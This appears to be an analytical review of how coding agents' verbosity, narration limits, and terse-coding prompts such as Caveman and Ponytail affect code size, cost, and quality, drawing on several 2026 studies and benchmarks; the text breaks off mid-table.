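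Models of similar strength can differ greatly in how much code they write. *Why does GPT write 5x more code than Claude?* (Fable, 2026) analyzed about 30,000 Python programs that models wrote for WeirdML, a machine learning benchmark. Recent GPT models wrote far longer programs than recent Claude models, and the extra length came from code rather than comments. The GPT programs trained many candidate models, chose among them or blended them, and added fallbacks and logging. The extra code may be worthwhile if it produces better results. Fable is an AI model made by Anthropic, which also makes Claude, so it may not be neutral.

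The evidence that capability itself causes bloat is therefore weak, and model family may matter more. *A Causal Perspective on Measuring, Explaining and Mitigating Smells in LLM-Generated Code* similarly reports that model architecture and prompt wording decisively influence code smells.

### What messy code costs an agent

Agents have to read the code they work on, so messy code could make them slower or less accurate. To test this, Trivedi and Schmitt created six pairs of codebases that behaved the same but differed in cleanliness. For three pairs, an agent made clean code messier by merging small functions, duplicating logic and adding dead code. For the other three, an agent cleaned up messy code.

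Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, for 660 runs in all. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code, which is practically no difference. The cleaner code did save some work:

| Agent's behavior | Change on cleaner code |
|---|---|
| Tokens read | −7.1% |
| Tokens written | −8.5% |
| Length of reasoning | −11.1% |
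| Returns to files it had already edited | −33.8% |
| Different files opened | +3.2% |

The savings varied widely by task. Apart from six simple control tasks, the agent read fewer tokens on the cleaner side in 16 tasks and more in 11. It saved 10.7% on tasks involving several parts of a program, but nothing on tasks in a single dense region of code.

Two examples show why. In one project, the cleanup replaced two functions of several hundred lines each with short ones that called named helpers. The agent could search for the helper it needed, and it read 35% fewer tokens. In another, the cleanup added helpers around the main logic without simplifying it, and the agent read 8% more tokens.

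The cleaner code had more lines in four of the six pairs. In one of those, it had 19% more lines, but the agent read 29% fewer tokens. The savings seem to come from better organization, so telling an agent to write fewer lines might lose them if the agent merged useful helper functions into one long function. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells SonarQube. All the results they report come from one combination of agent and model. They ran the tasks with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but left out those results because it passed too few tests for a clear comparison.

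*Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) also found that models generally needed more input tokens to write tests for less maintainable code, even after the researchers controlled for the number of lines.

Messy code may also cause failures that Trivedi and Schmitt's tasks didn't reveal. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) took human and agent versions of a change that had passed the same tests, then had an agent make a further change to each. The further change failed more often on agent-written code, with gaps of up to 13.1% in the success rate. The clearest predictors of these failures were subtle differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors, which a line count would not reveal. However, the study of 802 developers cites a controlled experiment in which people found code that others had written with AI help no harder to extend than code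 written without it.

### What it costs people

The main harm to people may be that they no longer understand their own programs. Developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described accepting code because it worked and putting off understanding it, a problem the researchers call comprehension debt. One spoke of finding 10,000 or 20,000 lines to read. Another complained that the agent wrote extremely long functions and added to the existing structure instead of changing it, even when the agent had written that structure itself.

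*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss of understanding in an experiment with 54 computer science students. Each student built a web game based on tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, while the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterward, the students answered 12 questions about their own program without seeing all of it. They then had 20 minutes to add new features with only the chatbot's help.

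The students with the agent finished the original game faster and more accurately, but scored much lower on the questions. They did only slightly better at adding features, even though they had started with more complete games. After the researchers accounted for that head start, the agent group did worse than the chatbot group. The students still preferred agents, which they found quick and easy to use.

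This experiment compares writing code with having an agent write it, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from bloat. Even a short program can be hard to remember if someone else wrote it. Students who used the agent understood their programs better when it had written simpler code. But this is only a correlation, and students who knew what they were doing may have asked for simpler code.

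## Telling coding agents to talk less

Narration, the messages a coding agent writes to the user as it works, costs money and takes time to read. Anthropic limited it, but withdrew the limit in April 2026 after finding that it seemed to make its coding agent worse at coding. This is surprising because asking for less narration, unlike asking for less code, shouldn't change the program.

### Anthropic's word limit

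Claude Opus 4.7 wrote more than its predecessor, which made it better at hard problems but used more output tokens, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. While preparing Claude Code for the new model, Anthropic tried to reduce the verbosity through training, product design and prompting. It added a line to the system prompt instructing the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls (requests to read a file, edit code or run a command) and to keep final responses to at most 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

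Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, so Anthropic released the change with Opus 4.7 on April 16. While investigating complaints about Claude Code, the company ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20.

Most of the complaints had nothing to do with the word limit, since they began in early March. Anthropic traced the earlier complaints to two faults in how Claude Code handled reasoning. On March 4, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, and it reversed the change on April 7. On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed the bug on April 10, six days before it released the word limit.

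The evidence against the limit is fairly thin. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, give its size or say whether the 3% drop is in percentage points or relative to the earlier score. When a company runs many evaluations, one may show a drop by chance, although chance is a less likely explanation for a drop on two models. Anthropic also blames the limit "in combination with other prompt changes", so the limit might have done less harm alone.

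InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes a Reddit user who reported that brevity instructions remained in the prompt after April 20. The user wrote a script to counter them and saw better results, which InfoQ takes as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But this is one person's experience, and the script also countered other suspected problems, such as guidance against rereading files.

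Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It also promises to release gradually any change that could make the model less capable.

### Agents that talk like cavemen

Caveman, an add-on by the developer Julius Brussee, makes agents write in clipped phrases but leaves code, commands and error messages alone. It began as a joke in April 2026 and now has more than 100,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub. It is advertised as cutting output tokens by 65%.

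That figure is the average saving on ten tasks listed in Tessl's copy of the add-on's documentation. The savings ranged from 22% to 87%. Many of the tasks were questions that a chatbot could answer in a single reply, such as how two Git commands differ. Prose makes up much less of an agent's output. Cavaglione (2026), in *I Tested The Viral Caveman Prompt On 100 Coding Tasks*, found that only 13.3% of what Claude Code wrote was prose, and the rest was code, commands and other structured text.

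Cavaglione used SWE-bench Pro, a set of real problems from open-source projects. In *Does Speaking to Agents Like Cavemen Really Save 65% of Tokens?*, the software company JetBrains reports a similar experiment on SkillsBench, whose tasks have automatic tests and allow partial credit. Each experiment ran Claude Code on one set of tasks with and without Caveman.

| | JetBrains | Cavaglione |
|---|---|---|
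| Model | Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Tasks compared | 82 | 92 |
| Change in output tokens | −8.5% | −14% |
| Result without Caveman | Average score of 0.326 | 86 solved |
| Result with Caveman | Average score of 0.311 | 83 solved |
| Better with Caveman | 8 | 4 |
| Worse with Caveman | 10 | 7 |
| Same result | 64 | 81 |

JetBrains forced Caveman on for every reply, so people who leave the agent to activate it will probably save less. An early trial with ten tasks showed a 29.5% saving, but this fell to 6.7% when JetBrains ran ten tasks three times each.

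Cost was even less predictable. Cavaglione's total bill fell by 12%, while JetBrains' rose by 11.6%. JetBrains' whole increase came from one task that cost $8.29 with Caveman and $0.33 without it. An earlier trial had included an expensive run of the same task without Caveman, so Caveman probably didn't cause the high cost. With that task excluded, Caveman cut JetBrains' bill by about 10%.

With Caveman, Cavaglione's average run fell from 15,300 output tokens to 13,200, but shorter messages explain only part of that drop. The share of prose fell from 13.3% to 9.5%. If those shares hold for the average run, prose shrank by about 800 tokens and everything else by about 1,300. The agent also took an average of 39 turns instead of 42. Either Caveman changed how the agent worked, or the runs differed by chance.

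On a third of the tasks, the agent wrote more with Caveman. In the worst case, its output doubled. After fixing the problem, it kept searching the project and unnecessarily edited a second file, for a total of 69 tool calls instead of 24. Cavaglione argues that agents told to be terse tend to use what they save for extra exploration. But each task ran only once with each prompt, so this could be ordinary variation between runs. Such variation could also explain why only 3 of the 79 tasks solved with both prompts had identical patches.

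### Two words instead of an add-on

The much simpler instruction "be brief." may work about as well as Caveman. *Benchmarking Caveman compression plugin*, by a developer who posts as max-t-dev, compared the two on 24 prompts and found that the answers were similar in quality and length. Each prompt ran only once with each instruction, and the test used single answers rather than long agent sessions.

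Caveman's own documentation now calls "be concise" the real baseline. It gives these results for ten programming questions put to Claude Opus 5.5:

| Instruction | Output tokens | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,983 | – |
| "Answer concisely." | 4,334 | 38% |
| Caveman | 4,119 | 41% |
| Caveman's stronger "ultracave" mode | 2,693 | 61% |

Caveman's rules also add about 1,160 tokens to the input, which could cancel out its small advantage over the plain request in a short conversation.

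The documentation also cites *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026), which tested clipped answers on eight models. It used the same five benchmarks as Hakim's brevity experiment, which Caveman's promoters also cite. On three of the four commercial models, clipped answers cut the cost per question by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4. With GPT-5.4, they saved money on only two benchmarks because most of the billed output was hidden reasoning. The comparison somewhat overstates the savings, since the normal prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in full sentences. Clipping the user's question instead of the answer lowered accuracy, and it raised costs on most of the commercial models because they wrote longer answers.

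### What a small test can miss

JetBrains found no measurable loss of quality, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's 3% drop. But its test was too small to detect a loss of that size. Let $d_i$ be the score on task $i$ with Caveman minus the score without it. For $n$ tasks, the standard error of the average difference, a measure of how far chance is likely to move it, is about

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2 - \frac{\left(\sum_i d_i\right)^2}{n}}$$

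The 64 tied tasks add nothing to either sum. Scores run from 0 to 1, so each of the other 18 tasks adds at most 1 to the first sum. The standard error is therefore at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{18}}{82} \approx 0.052$$

or about 5 percentage points. It would reach this limit only if every untied task went from complete failure to complete success, or the reverse. Partial credit makes the true figure smaller, but perhaps not by much, because JetBrains saw individual tasks flip between passing and failing when it repeated them.

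At the upper limit, the 95% range around the measured 1.5-point loss runs from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 9. If Caveman really lowered scores by 3 points, a test like this would find a statistically significant difference less than one time in ten. An 80% chance of detecting that loss would require a standard error of about 1.1 points, which means about 1,900 tasks if results flipped at the same rate. Running each task several times would reduce the number of tasks needed.

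Cavaglione's test has the same problem. The measured loss was 3.3 points. Eleven tasks had different outcomes, which gives a standard error of 3.6 points and an uncertainty range from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 4.

Both tests are therefore compatible with a loss like Anthropic's or with no loss. They also used different models from Anthropic's and a different instruction. Anthropic set word limits, while Caveman mainly changes the phrasing. Chen and colleagues found that models accepted more false premises under length limits than under general requests for brevity, but nobody has shown that this difference holds for coding agents.

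### Could narration help the agent work?

Anthropic doesn't explain why its word limit might have hurt coding. The agent's narration may also serve as its notes. At each step, the model works from the text in its context, which includes the user's request, the results of its tool calls and its own earlier messages.

Suppose an agent reads several files and writes that a bug comes from a time-zone conversion, but that the billing code relies on the current behavior. When it edits the conversion thirty steps later, it can still read that note. If a word limit had made it leave out the part about billing, it might break the billing code. Writing the note may also have helped it notice the problem.

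Narration often repeats information the agent has elsewhere, though. The same point may appear in a test it has already written, or in its reasoning if the product keeps that in the context. Cutting the narration would then do no harm.

Nobody seems to have tested removing an agent's narration while leaving its reasoning intact. The closest experiments remove the reasoning. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a second model to score how predictable each block of an agent's past reasoning was. After each step, they deleted the most predictable 80% of that step's blocks and kept all actions and tool results. On 260 tasks, the average score rose slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718, and the agent wrote 14% fewer tokens.

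Wang and colleagues found that an agent's reasoning mattered more when it held a plan or conclusion not yet recorded elsewhere, such as in code or a file. For unrecorded plans and conclusions, the risk that the agent would later have to work something out again, reason further or change its plan was 67%, compared with 36% once they were recorded. Part of this gap could arise because unrecorded plans are more common early in a task, when an agent has more left to work out. In their small controlled tests, which give more direct evidence, deleting the latest reasoning lowered the score, but clearing it after the agent had written the relevant code did not.

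*Agent-Omit* (2026) also found that timing mattered. Removing an agent's thoughts from the middle of a task improved accuracy and saved tokens, but removing them from the first or last turns did harm. A uniform limit like Anthropic's 25 words applies equally to an opening plan and a routine update.

More working text isn't always better either. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) made customer-service agents write down a thought before every step. This helped in a few cases, but GPT-4.1's score on retail tasks fell from 63% to 52%.

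Anthropic's March bug was an accidental experiment of the same kind, because it deleted reasoning that the agent still needed. Users complained that Claude Code became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Although these are complaints rather than measurements, they are what one would expect from an agent that had lost its earlier reasoning.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* tells developers who are moving from older setups to remove requests for plans and status updates, because these requests can make the model stop before it has finished. GPT-5.3-Codex labels each message as commentary or a final answer, and developers must preserve these labels or performance may drop significantly. The labels help the model avoid stopping early, so this warning doesn't show that the model needs the information in its commentary. OpenAI recommends updates of one or two sentences every one to three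 steps, with longer messages only at major milestones.

### Replies the user can understand

Clipped narration may hurt users even if it doesn't hurt the agent. Cavaglione points out that the messages between tool calls show why an agent is doing something, which gives the user a chance to correct it. On one task, the normal agent wrote 20 such messages and the Caveman version wrote two.

Agents' final replies can also be unusable, and a word limit might make this worse. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied 480 replies from eight models working on research and business projects. It counted a reply as a failure if the user couldn't understand it from what they had already seen, if it was in the wrong language, or if it didn't answer the request. An AI reader, which agreed with the majority of five human annotators 82% of the time,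 marked 54% of the replies as failures. The rate was 70% after three or more turns of tool use.

Many failed replies used names that the agent had invented while working or referred to material the user had never seen. One reply cited "R07" and "R09", which were the agent's identifiers for two research papers. The reply would have needed more words to tell the reader which papers these were.

Jiang and colleagues then tried different instructions at 256 points in these projects:

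| Method | Replies that failed | Errors and omissions per reply |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 52% | 1.41 |
| Tell the agent what the user has seen | 50% | 1.34 |
| List what the reply must contain | 43% | 1.07 |
| Have another model rewrite the reply using that list | 36% | 1.13 |

According to the list, the agent should answer the latest message first, then report what it did, the result, the next step and where to check the evidence. It should also define every name the user hadn't seen. The experiment didn't test word limits, but 100 words might not be enough for all of this after a long task.

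Compressed wording can be hard to read even when it contains the right information. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, found that recent models often use constructions that slow readers down, such as long strings of nouns and rare word combinations. To test whether pressure for brevity could contribute, they trained a model with a penalty for length. It learned to choose shorter constructions even when these made its writing less like a human's, and this preference extended to constructions that weren't in the training. Asking for brevity in a prompt may not have the same effect as training for it. Clark and colleagues also inferred difficulty from the wording instead of timing readers. Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer of these constructions than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, so newer models don't always get worse.

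## Telling coding agents to write less code

An agent told to write less code can lower the line count by leaving out an unneeded feature, reusing existing code, dropping a safety check, or putting three statements on one line. But dropping the check may break the program, and putting the statements on one line changes only the formatting.

YAGNI, short for "you aren't gonna need it", is the principle that programmers shouldn't build something until they need it. It dates from the 1990s. In June 2026 a developer released Ponytail, a skill that applies the principle to coding agents. A skill is a file of instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of work. Ponytail had more than 82,000 stars on GitHub by August, according to InfoQ's *Ponytail Agent Skill Corrects Its Own Benchmark After Contributor Challenge* (2026).

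### Ponytail's ladder

Ponytail gives the agent a series of questions to work through before it writes any code. Ponytail's website lists seven steps, and the agent stops at the first one that settles the matter:

1. **Does this need to exist?** If the need is only speculative, skip it.
2. **Is it already in the codebase?** If so, reuse it.
3. **Does the standard library do it?** The standard library is the code that comes with a programming language.
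4. **Does the platform do it?** A web browser, for example, has many features built in.
5. **Does an installed dependency do it?** A dependency is an outside package that the project uses. The agent may use one the project already has, but shouldn't add another.
6. **Can it be one line?** If so, write one line.
7. **Otherwise,** write the minimum code that works.

For example, a user might ask for a date picker on a web form. The form needs a date, so the agent can't skip the feature. If neither the project nor the standard library has a date picker, the agent reaches the fourth step. Browsers have a built-in date field, so the agent writes `<input type="date">` and stops. Without Ponytail, the agent might install a date-picker package, write code to connect it to the form and add a stylesheet. In the maker's own test, the date picker took 404 lines without Ponytail and 23 with it.

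The browser's built-in date field won't suit every project. For example, a hotel's booking form may need to show which nights are free, and the built-in field can't do that. In that case the agent should move to the next option on the ladder.

The second step is a later addition, since an early copy of Ponytail's documentation has only six. It is meant to prevent duplicated functions.

Ponytail also requires the agent to understand the problem before starting on the ladder. The agent must not cut security measures, accessibility features, error handling that prevents data loss, or validation of input from outside the program. If it deliberately takes a shortcut, it should leave a comment explaining the shortcut's limits and how to replace it.

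### From 94% to 15%

Ponytail's maker first tested it by giving three Claude models five small coding tasks, such as checking that an email address is valid or adding up a column in a data file. The models answered each task in a single reply, without a project to work in. With Ponytail, the replies contained 80% to 94% less code.

Colin Eberhardt, chief technology officer of the software consultancy Scott Logic (2026), found a flaw in this comparison. Without Ponytail, the models often offered several solutions to the same task, and the test counted the lines in all of them. He reran it on Claude Haiku and tried some short instructions of his own:

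| Instruction | Average lines of code |
|---|---|
| None | 108 |
| Give one example, with no commentary or usage examples | 16 |
| The same, plus "Follow YAGNI principles" | 10.4 |
| Ponytail | 8.25 |
| One example, plus "Follow YAGNI principles, and one-liner solutions" | 6.9 |

Asking for a single example removed 92 of the 108 lines. Most of Ponytail's apparent reduction therefore came from cutting alternatives that a coding agent would probably not have put in a project anyway. Compared with the 16-line version, Ponytail cut the code by 48%, the three words "Follow YAGNI principles" cut it by 35%, and the seven-word version cut it by 57%. These differences amount to a few lines on five tiny tasks, so they can't establish which instruction is best. They do suggest that a model can apply the principle when given little more than its name.

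The maker accepted the criticism and built a more realistic test. Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 4.5, added 12 features to an existing web application, with four runs for each feature. Ponytail reduced the code by 54% on average, ranging from 94% for the date picker to almost nothing for features that already needed little code. The maker now describes the earlier figure, which was wrongly presented as typical in the first test, as the most that Ponytail can save on a single task.

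An average like this depends heavily on which features are tested. JetBrains' *Ponytail Skill for Claude Code* (2026) ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 on 80 tasks that were not chosen with over-building in mind, once with Ponytail and once without. The tasks came from SkillsBench, the benchmark JetBrains had also used for Caveman. The median saving was 15.4%, and the total fell from 10,205 lines to 8,756. Even this smaller effect is uncertain, because if Ponytail did nothing, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 9% of the time.

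The evidence on cost is stronger. The typical task cost 10.3% less with Ponytail (p = 0.004) and took 11% less time. The saving may not carry over to every model. According to Ponytail's documentation, a model that already writes tersely, such as GPT-5.5, can use more tokens reasoning about the ladder than it saves in code.

JetBrains' result is compatible with the maker's 54%. SkillsBench consists mostly of data, analysis and repair work, with few of the web features that agents tend to over-build. The two tests also used different models, and one reported a mean and the other a median.

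### Room to over-build

Ponytail saved the most on JetBrains' larger programs. The reduction reached 31% where the ordinary agent wrote a lot of code, but the typical task didn't change where the agent wrote very little.

This pattern is plausible, but JetBrains notes that its way of grouping the tasks can exaggerate it. As with the problems Hakim selected, some of the longest ordinary programs were probably long by chance, so a second run would tend to produce shorter ones even without Ponytail.

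One of JetBrains' examples shows what the agent can safely cut. The task was to export a 3D scene to a file, rotated to suit another program. Without Ponytail, the agent created a container, put the scene inside it, rotated the container and named each intermediate result. With Ponytail, it rotated the scene itself, which reduced ten statements to five. Both versions got full marks.

There may be less to cut from bug fixes. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) used tests to estimate how much of each patch was necessary. On average, about 11% of the code units in agents' patches were unneeded, versus about 14% in developers' patches for the same problems. Most of the agents' extra edits were to tests. Outside the test files, agents changed only 9% more lines than developers did.

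Tests are a crude guide to what a program needs, because a useful line may do something that no test checks. In a calibration on developers' patches, tests alone classed 33% of the code units as unneeded, while a stricter method classed only 3% as unneeded. An agent that deleted everything its tests didn't require could therefore remove much useful code.

### What the shorter programs lost

Ponytail did not detectably change how well the agent did JetBrains' tasks. Scores were the same on 65 tasks, slightly worse on nine and slightly better on six. As with JetBrains' Caveman test, 80 tasks are too few to rule out a small drop in scores. The graders checked only whether the agent had completed the task, so they could have missed a security hole or a lack of input checks.

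*Does writing less code cost you quality?* was a smaller test that measured quality more broadly. Claude Opus 4.8 built 12 programs with and without Ponytail, which roughly halved both the code and the tokens used to generate it. Two judges scored both versions of each program from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, without knowing which version used Ponytail. The Ponytail versions scored about one point lower on average. They were almost as readable, but scored much lower on robustness and readiness for real use.

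The loss in quality depended on the kind of program. User interfaces shrank the most and lost the least quality. Data-processing and command-line programs lost more quality because the agent left out code for unusual cases. On a task that only involved reorganizing existing code, both versions of the agent gave the same one-line answer.

Twelve programs are a small sample, and judges may reward visible precautions that a program doesn't need. But the judges also found cases that the shorter programs didn't handle, so the lower scores probably reflect some real faults.

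Ponytail's maker ran a separate safety test that tried to make the agents leave out necessary protections. The table combines that test's results with those from the 12 web features. The short prompt is based on Eberhardt's seven words.

| Instruction | Lines of code | Tokens | Cost | Time | Protections kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ponytail | −54% | −22% | −20% | −27% | 100% |
| YAGNI and one-liners | −33% | −14% | −21% | −30% | 95% |
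| Caveman | −20% | +7% | +3% | +2% | 100% |

The short prompt dropped one guard. This is the risk one would expect, since a request for one-line solutions doesn't mention input checks, while Ponytail's rules say to keep them. (A program can pass its ordinary tests without the guard and still fail on bad input.)

One lapse is weak evidence, though. If a single missing guard lowered the score to 95%, the test had about 20 checks. A perfect score on 20 checks is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, so the result doesn't show that Ponytail is safe, or even safer than the short prompt.

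In Ponytail's own table, the short prompt reduced lines, tokens, cost and time, and was slightly cheaper and faster than Ponytail. This contradicts the documentation's claim that only Ponytail reduced all four. Ponytail's clearest advantage over the short prompt in this test was that it wrote less code.

The maker has since designed a larger benchmark. Ponytail (2026) describes 39 tasks, each run five times with Claude Opus 5.5, including bug fixes and cases that involve security or privacy. Eighteen have hidden checks for correctness and safety. This is a better design than counting lines, but 18 tasks are few for estimating how often an agent drops a necessary guard.

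### Instructions, examples or both

Ponytail combines rules with examples, so its results don't reveal how much each contributes. Bohr (2025), in *Show and Tell*, compared them separately. He asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a Python program that reads data files, checks that they have the right columns, calculates some statistics and saves the results. The request was always the same, but he used four system prompts:

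- **None:** an empty system prompt.
- **Instructions:** a request for minimal code, with no defensive coding unless required and no documentation unless a function's purpose is unclear. It ended, "Write the minimum code that works."
- **Examples:** two very short Python functions, without any rules.
- **Both:** the instructions together with the examples.

Bohr generated 40 programs with each prompt. He then showed the model its own program and asked it to improve the readability, maintainability and error handling.

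| System prompt | Tokens at first | Tokens after revision | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,560 | 2,826 | 266 (10%) |
| Examples | 2,036 | 2,304 | 268 (13%) |
| Instructions | 1,113 | 1,288 | 175 (16%) |
| Both | 759 | 885 | 126 (17%) |

Instructions shortened the first version far more than examples did, and combining the two shortened it most. Programs averaged 3.2 functions with no guidance, 4.4 with examples alone, and 2.0 with instructions alone, so the examples may have taught the model a structure as well as a length.

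Bohr concludes that instructions keep restraining the model when it revises its code, and that examples don't. This is true of the number of tokens added, but the programs written with instructions grew more than the others in proportion to their original length. The programs' final lengths are better evidence that brevity lasts. With instructions alone, the programs were 57% shorter than the unguided ones at first and 54% shorter after revision. With both instructions and examples, they were 70% shorter at first and 69% shorter after revision.

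The second request asked for improvements to an existing program but requested no new features, and Bohr tried only one round of it. Extending a program repeatedly is a harder test of whether its code stays concise. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) runs this test on agents, including some given an anti-slop prompt.

Much of what the instructions removed was documentation, as the prompt had asked. Without guidance, nearly every function and class had a description, but only 38% did with instructions and 28% with both. Whether having fewer descriptions is an improvement depends on who has to maintain the program, and Bohr didn't ask any developers to read the results.

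Bohr found that the number of checks and error handlers per line of code rose from 0.049 without guidance to 0.064 with instructions. This doesn't mean that the model added protection, because the programs were also much shorter. If lines of code fell in proportion to tokens, the total number of checks and error handlers dropped by about 43%. The true drop may be smaller, because some of the missing tokens were documentation.

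Of the 320 programs, 317 passed Bohr's test, but the test was very easy. It ran each program on one file with five rows and accepted any result that wasn't empty, or any statistics printed on the screen. A program that calculated the wrong average would have passed, and so would one that crashed on a damaged file. Bohr kept the test minimal because he was studying style, so his results can't rule out a loss of accuracy.

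### Fewer print statements and other changes

Asking a model to cut one kind of excess can also change the rest of the program. In *Token Signatures of Code*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for habits that distinguish one model's code from another's. They had each model write 1,000 programs for each of 22 machine learning tasks, then counted how often each program used particular words and symbols. They used a simple classifier to predict from these counts which model had written a program.

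The word "print" made Claude Sonnet 4.5's code recognizable. Print statements display messages while a program runs, and in one comparison Claude used an average of 22 per program, far more than OpenAI's o3. Wang and colleagues therefore told Claude to keep output minimal and include print statements only where the program strictly needed them.

The new prompt made Claude use "print" so much less that the classifier could separate the new programs from the old ones with 100% accuracy, mainly by counting that word. The researchers then removed "print" from the data, then the next most revealing word, and so on. Their measure of how well the classifier held up as they removed words was 106 for programs written with the two different prompts, compared with 1 for two sets written with the same prompt.

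The instruction evidently changed many habits besides the one it named. It didn't make Claude write like o3, though. The new programs were easier to tell apart from o3's (with a score of 174) than from Claude's old ones.

These figures don't show whether the other changes were good or bad. Wang and colleagues compared style and didn't measure whether the programs still worked as well. Fewer print statements don't necessarily mean less code either, since a model could delete 15 messages and add 15 lines of something else. Some of the deleted messages may also have been useful, such as any that reported progress during a long calculation.

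### Less code or less formatting

Code can also take up fewer tokens without becoming simpler. In many languages, spaces, indentation and line breaks help people read a program but don't change what it does. *The Hidden Cost of Readability* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a short Java program that takes 60 tokens with normal formatting and 47 without it, with identical statements. In a large sample of real files, stripping the formatting saved 14.7% of tokens in Java but only 4.0% in Python, where line breaks and indentation are part of the grammar.

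Pan and colleagues had a model fill in the missing middle section of programs. Removing the formatting from the code it was given cut input tokens by about a quarter, with little effect on accuracy. The code the model wrote hardly got shorter, because it usually still had normal formatting.

Telling the model to leave out formatting worked better on some models than on others. GPT-4o's output shrank by an average of 27% in Java, C++ and C#, with about the same accuracy. Gemini 1.5 also removed spaces and line breaks that the code needed to run, and its success rate in C++ fell from 67.2% to 11.1%. Both are old models, and current ones may handle the request better.

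This kind of saving makes sense for someone who pays by the token. Pan and colleagues built a tool that strips the formatting from code before the model reads it and restores the formatting before a person reads it. But the tool doesn't reduce bloat, because a duplicated function is still duplicated when it's all on one line.

A prompt that asks for one-liners may produce a simpler solution, or the same solution packed into fewer lines. Eberhardt's seven-word prompt produced the fewest lines in his test, but his line counts don't show which of these happened. Bohr's token counts are harder to reduce by rearranging lines, although they still include documentation.

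### Whether agents follow the instructions

An instruction file has no effect if the agent doesn't load it. JetBrains installed Ponytail as an ordinary skill and let Claude Code decide when to use it. The agent didn't use it in any of ten sessions, even though the skill's description includes an instruction to use it for any coding task. For this reason, Ponytail normally comes as a plugin that inserts its rules at the start of each session. For the 80-task test, JetBrains inserted the rules itself and checked that they reached the model every time.

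The agent didn't follow all the rules it was given. Under Ponytail's rules, the agent should leave a comment wherever it deliberately takes a shortcut, but JetBrains found only one such comment in 80 runs. Some runs may not have involved a shortcut, but users who rely on these comments to find code that needs more work will probably miss most of it.

Compliance can also weaken as the agent writes more. In a factorial experiment, which tests several conditions in combination, the odds that a coding agent followed an instruction fell by about 5.6% with each further function. If $p_0$ is the chance of compliance at the start, the chance $p_n$ after $n$ more functions is given by

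$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \times 0.944^n$$

An agent that complied 90% of the time at first would comply about 83% of the time after ten more functions and 61% after thirty. A short test could easily miss this gradual decline. For a rule that must always be followed, such as a ban on new dependencies, an automatic check on each change is safer than a line in an instruction file.

Writing a longer list of rules may not help. Anthropic staff have said that lists of prohibitions can harm newer models, which is consistent with the company's decision to cut most of Claude Code's system prompt. Most of Ponytail's ladder tells the agent what to use instead of new code, which may work better than telling it what to avoid. Neither JetBrains nor Ponytail's maker tested this by rewriting the ladder as a list of prohibitions.

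## Whether quality instructions reduce defects

Many programmers give quality instructions, which ask for clean, readable, efficient or secure code without asking for it to be short. The best evidence comes from the second half of Kadam's review, which tested ten ways of improving AI-written code on the same models and tasks. On its own, the quality instruction somewhat increased the number of likely faults and made the code longer.

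### What most studies leave out

This result is surprising because most published results are favorable. Kadam extracted 737 technique results from the 628 studies, and 76% of them were reported improvements in the quality the technique was meant to improve.

Of the 113 studies of prompts, 79 checked whether the code worked in addition to measuring the quality the prompt was meant to improve, but only 15 measured any other quality. A prompt could therefore have made code more secure but harder to read without anyone noticing.

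Many techniques also call the model several times to criticize or rewrite a draft. Researchers then compare the result with a single plain answer, so some of the improvement could come from the extra attempts alone.

### Why the budgets have to be equal

Suppose a model writes a clean program with probability $p$. If it writes $n$ programs independently, the chance that at least one of them is clean is

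$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Claude Opus 5.5 answered 470 programming requests taken from Stack Overflow, and with one attempt at each, 13% of its answers had no maintainability issues. Four independent attempts with the same prompt would therefore include at least one answer without such issues about 43% of the time.

Benefiting from this requires a way to pick the right attempt. In best-of-n sampling, the model generates $n$ answers and a program keeps the one that a ranking rule places first. Kadam's rule does not use the hidden tests. It runs each answer on the example tests in the request and discards those that fail. It then counts the findings of three static analyzers, giving some findings more weight than others, and keeps the answer with the lowest total.

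With four attempts, the share of clean programs rose from 13% to 25%, well short of 43%. One likely reason is that attempts at the same task tend to repeat the same mistakes. Another is that the final scoring used a different analyzer, SonarQube, which could count issues the ranking rule missed.

Still, the share of clean programs nearly doubled without a better prompt. A technique that calls the model four times therefore has to beat the best of four plain answers. Kadam compared techniques at budgets of one, four, eight and sixteen calls, and ran each configuration three times.

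### One call, with only the wording changed

A single call leaves nothing to rank, so any difference comes from the prompt. The table shows issue density, measured as before by SonarQube's maintainability issues per thousand lines of code, for the four models in the main experiment.

| Method | Claude Opus 5.5 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain answer | 21.4 | 29.2 | 26.5 | 28.9 |
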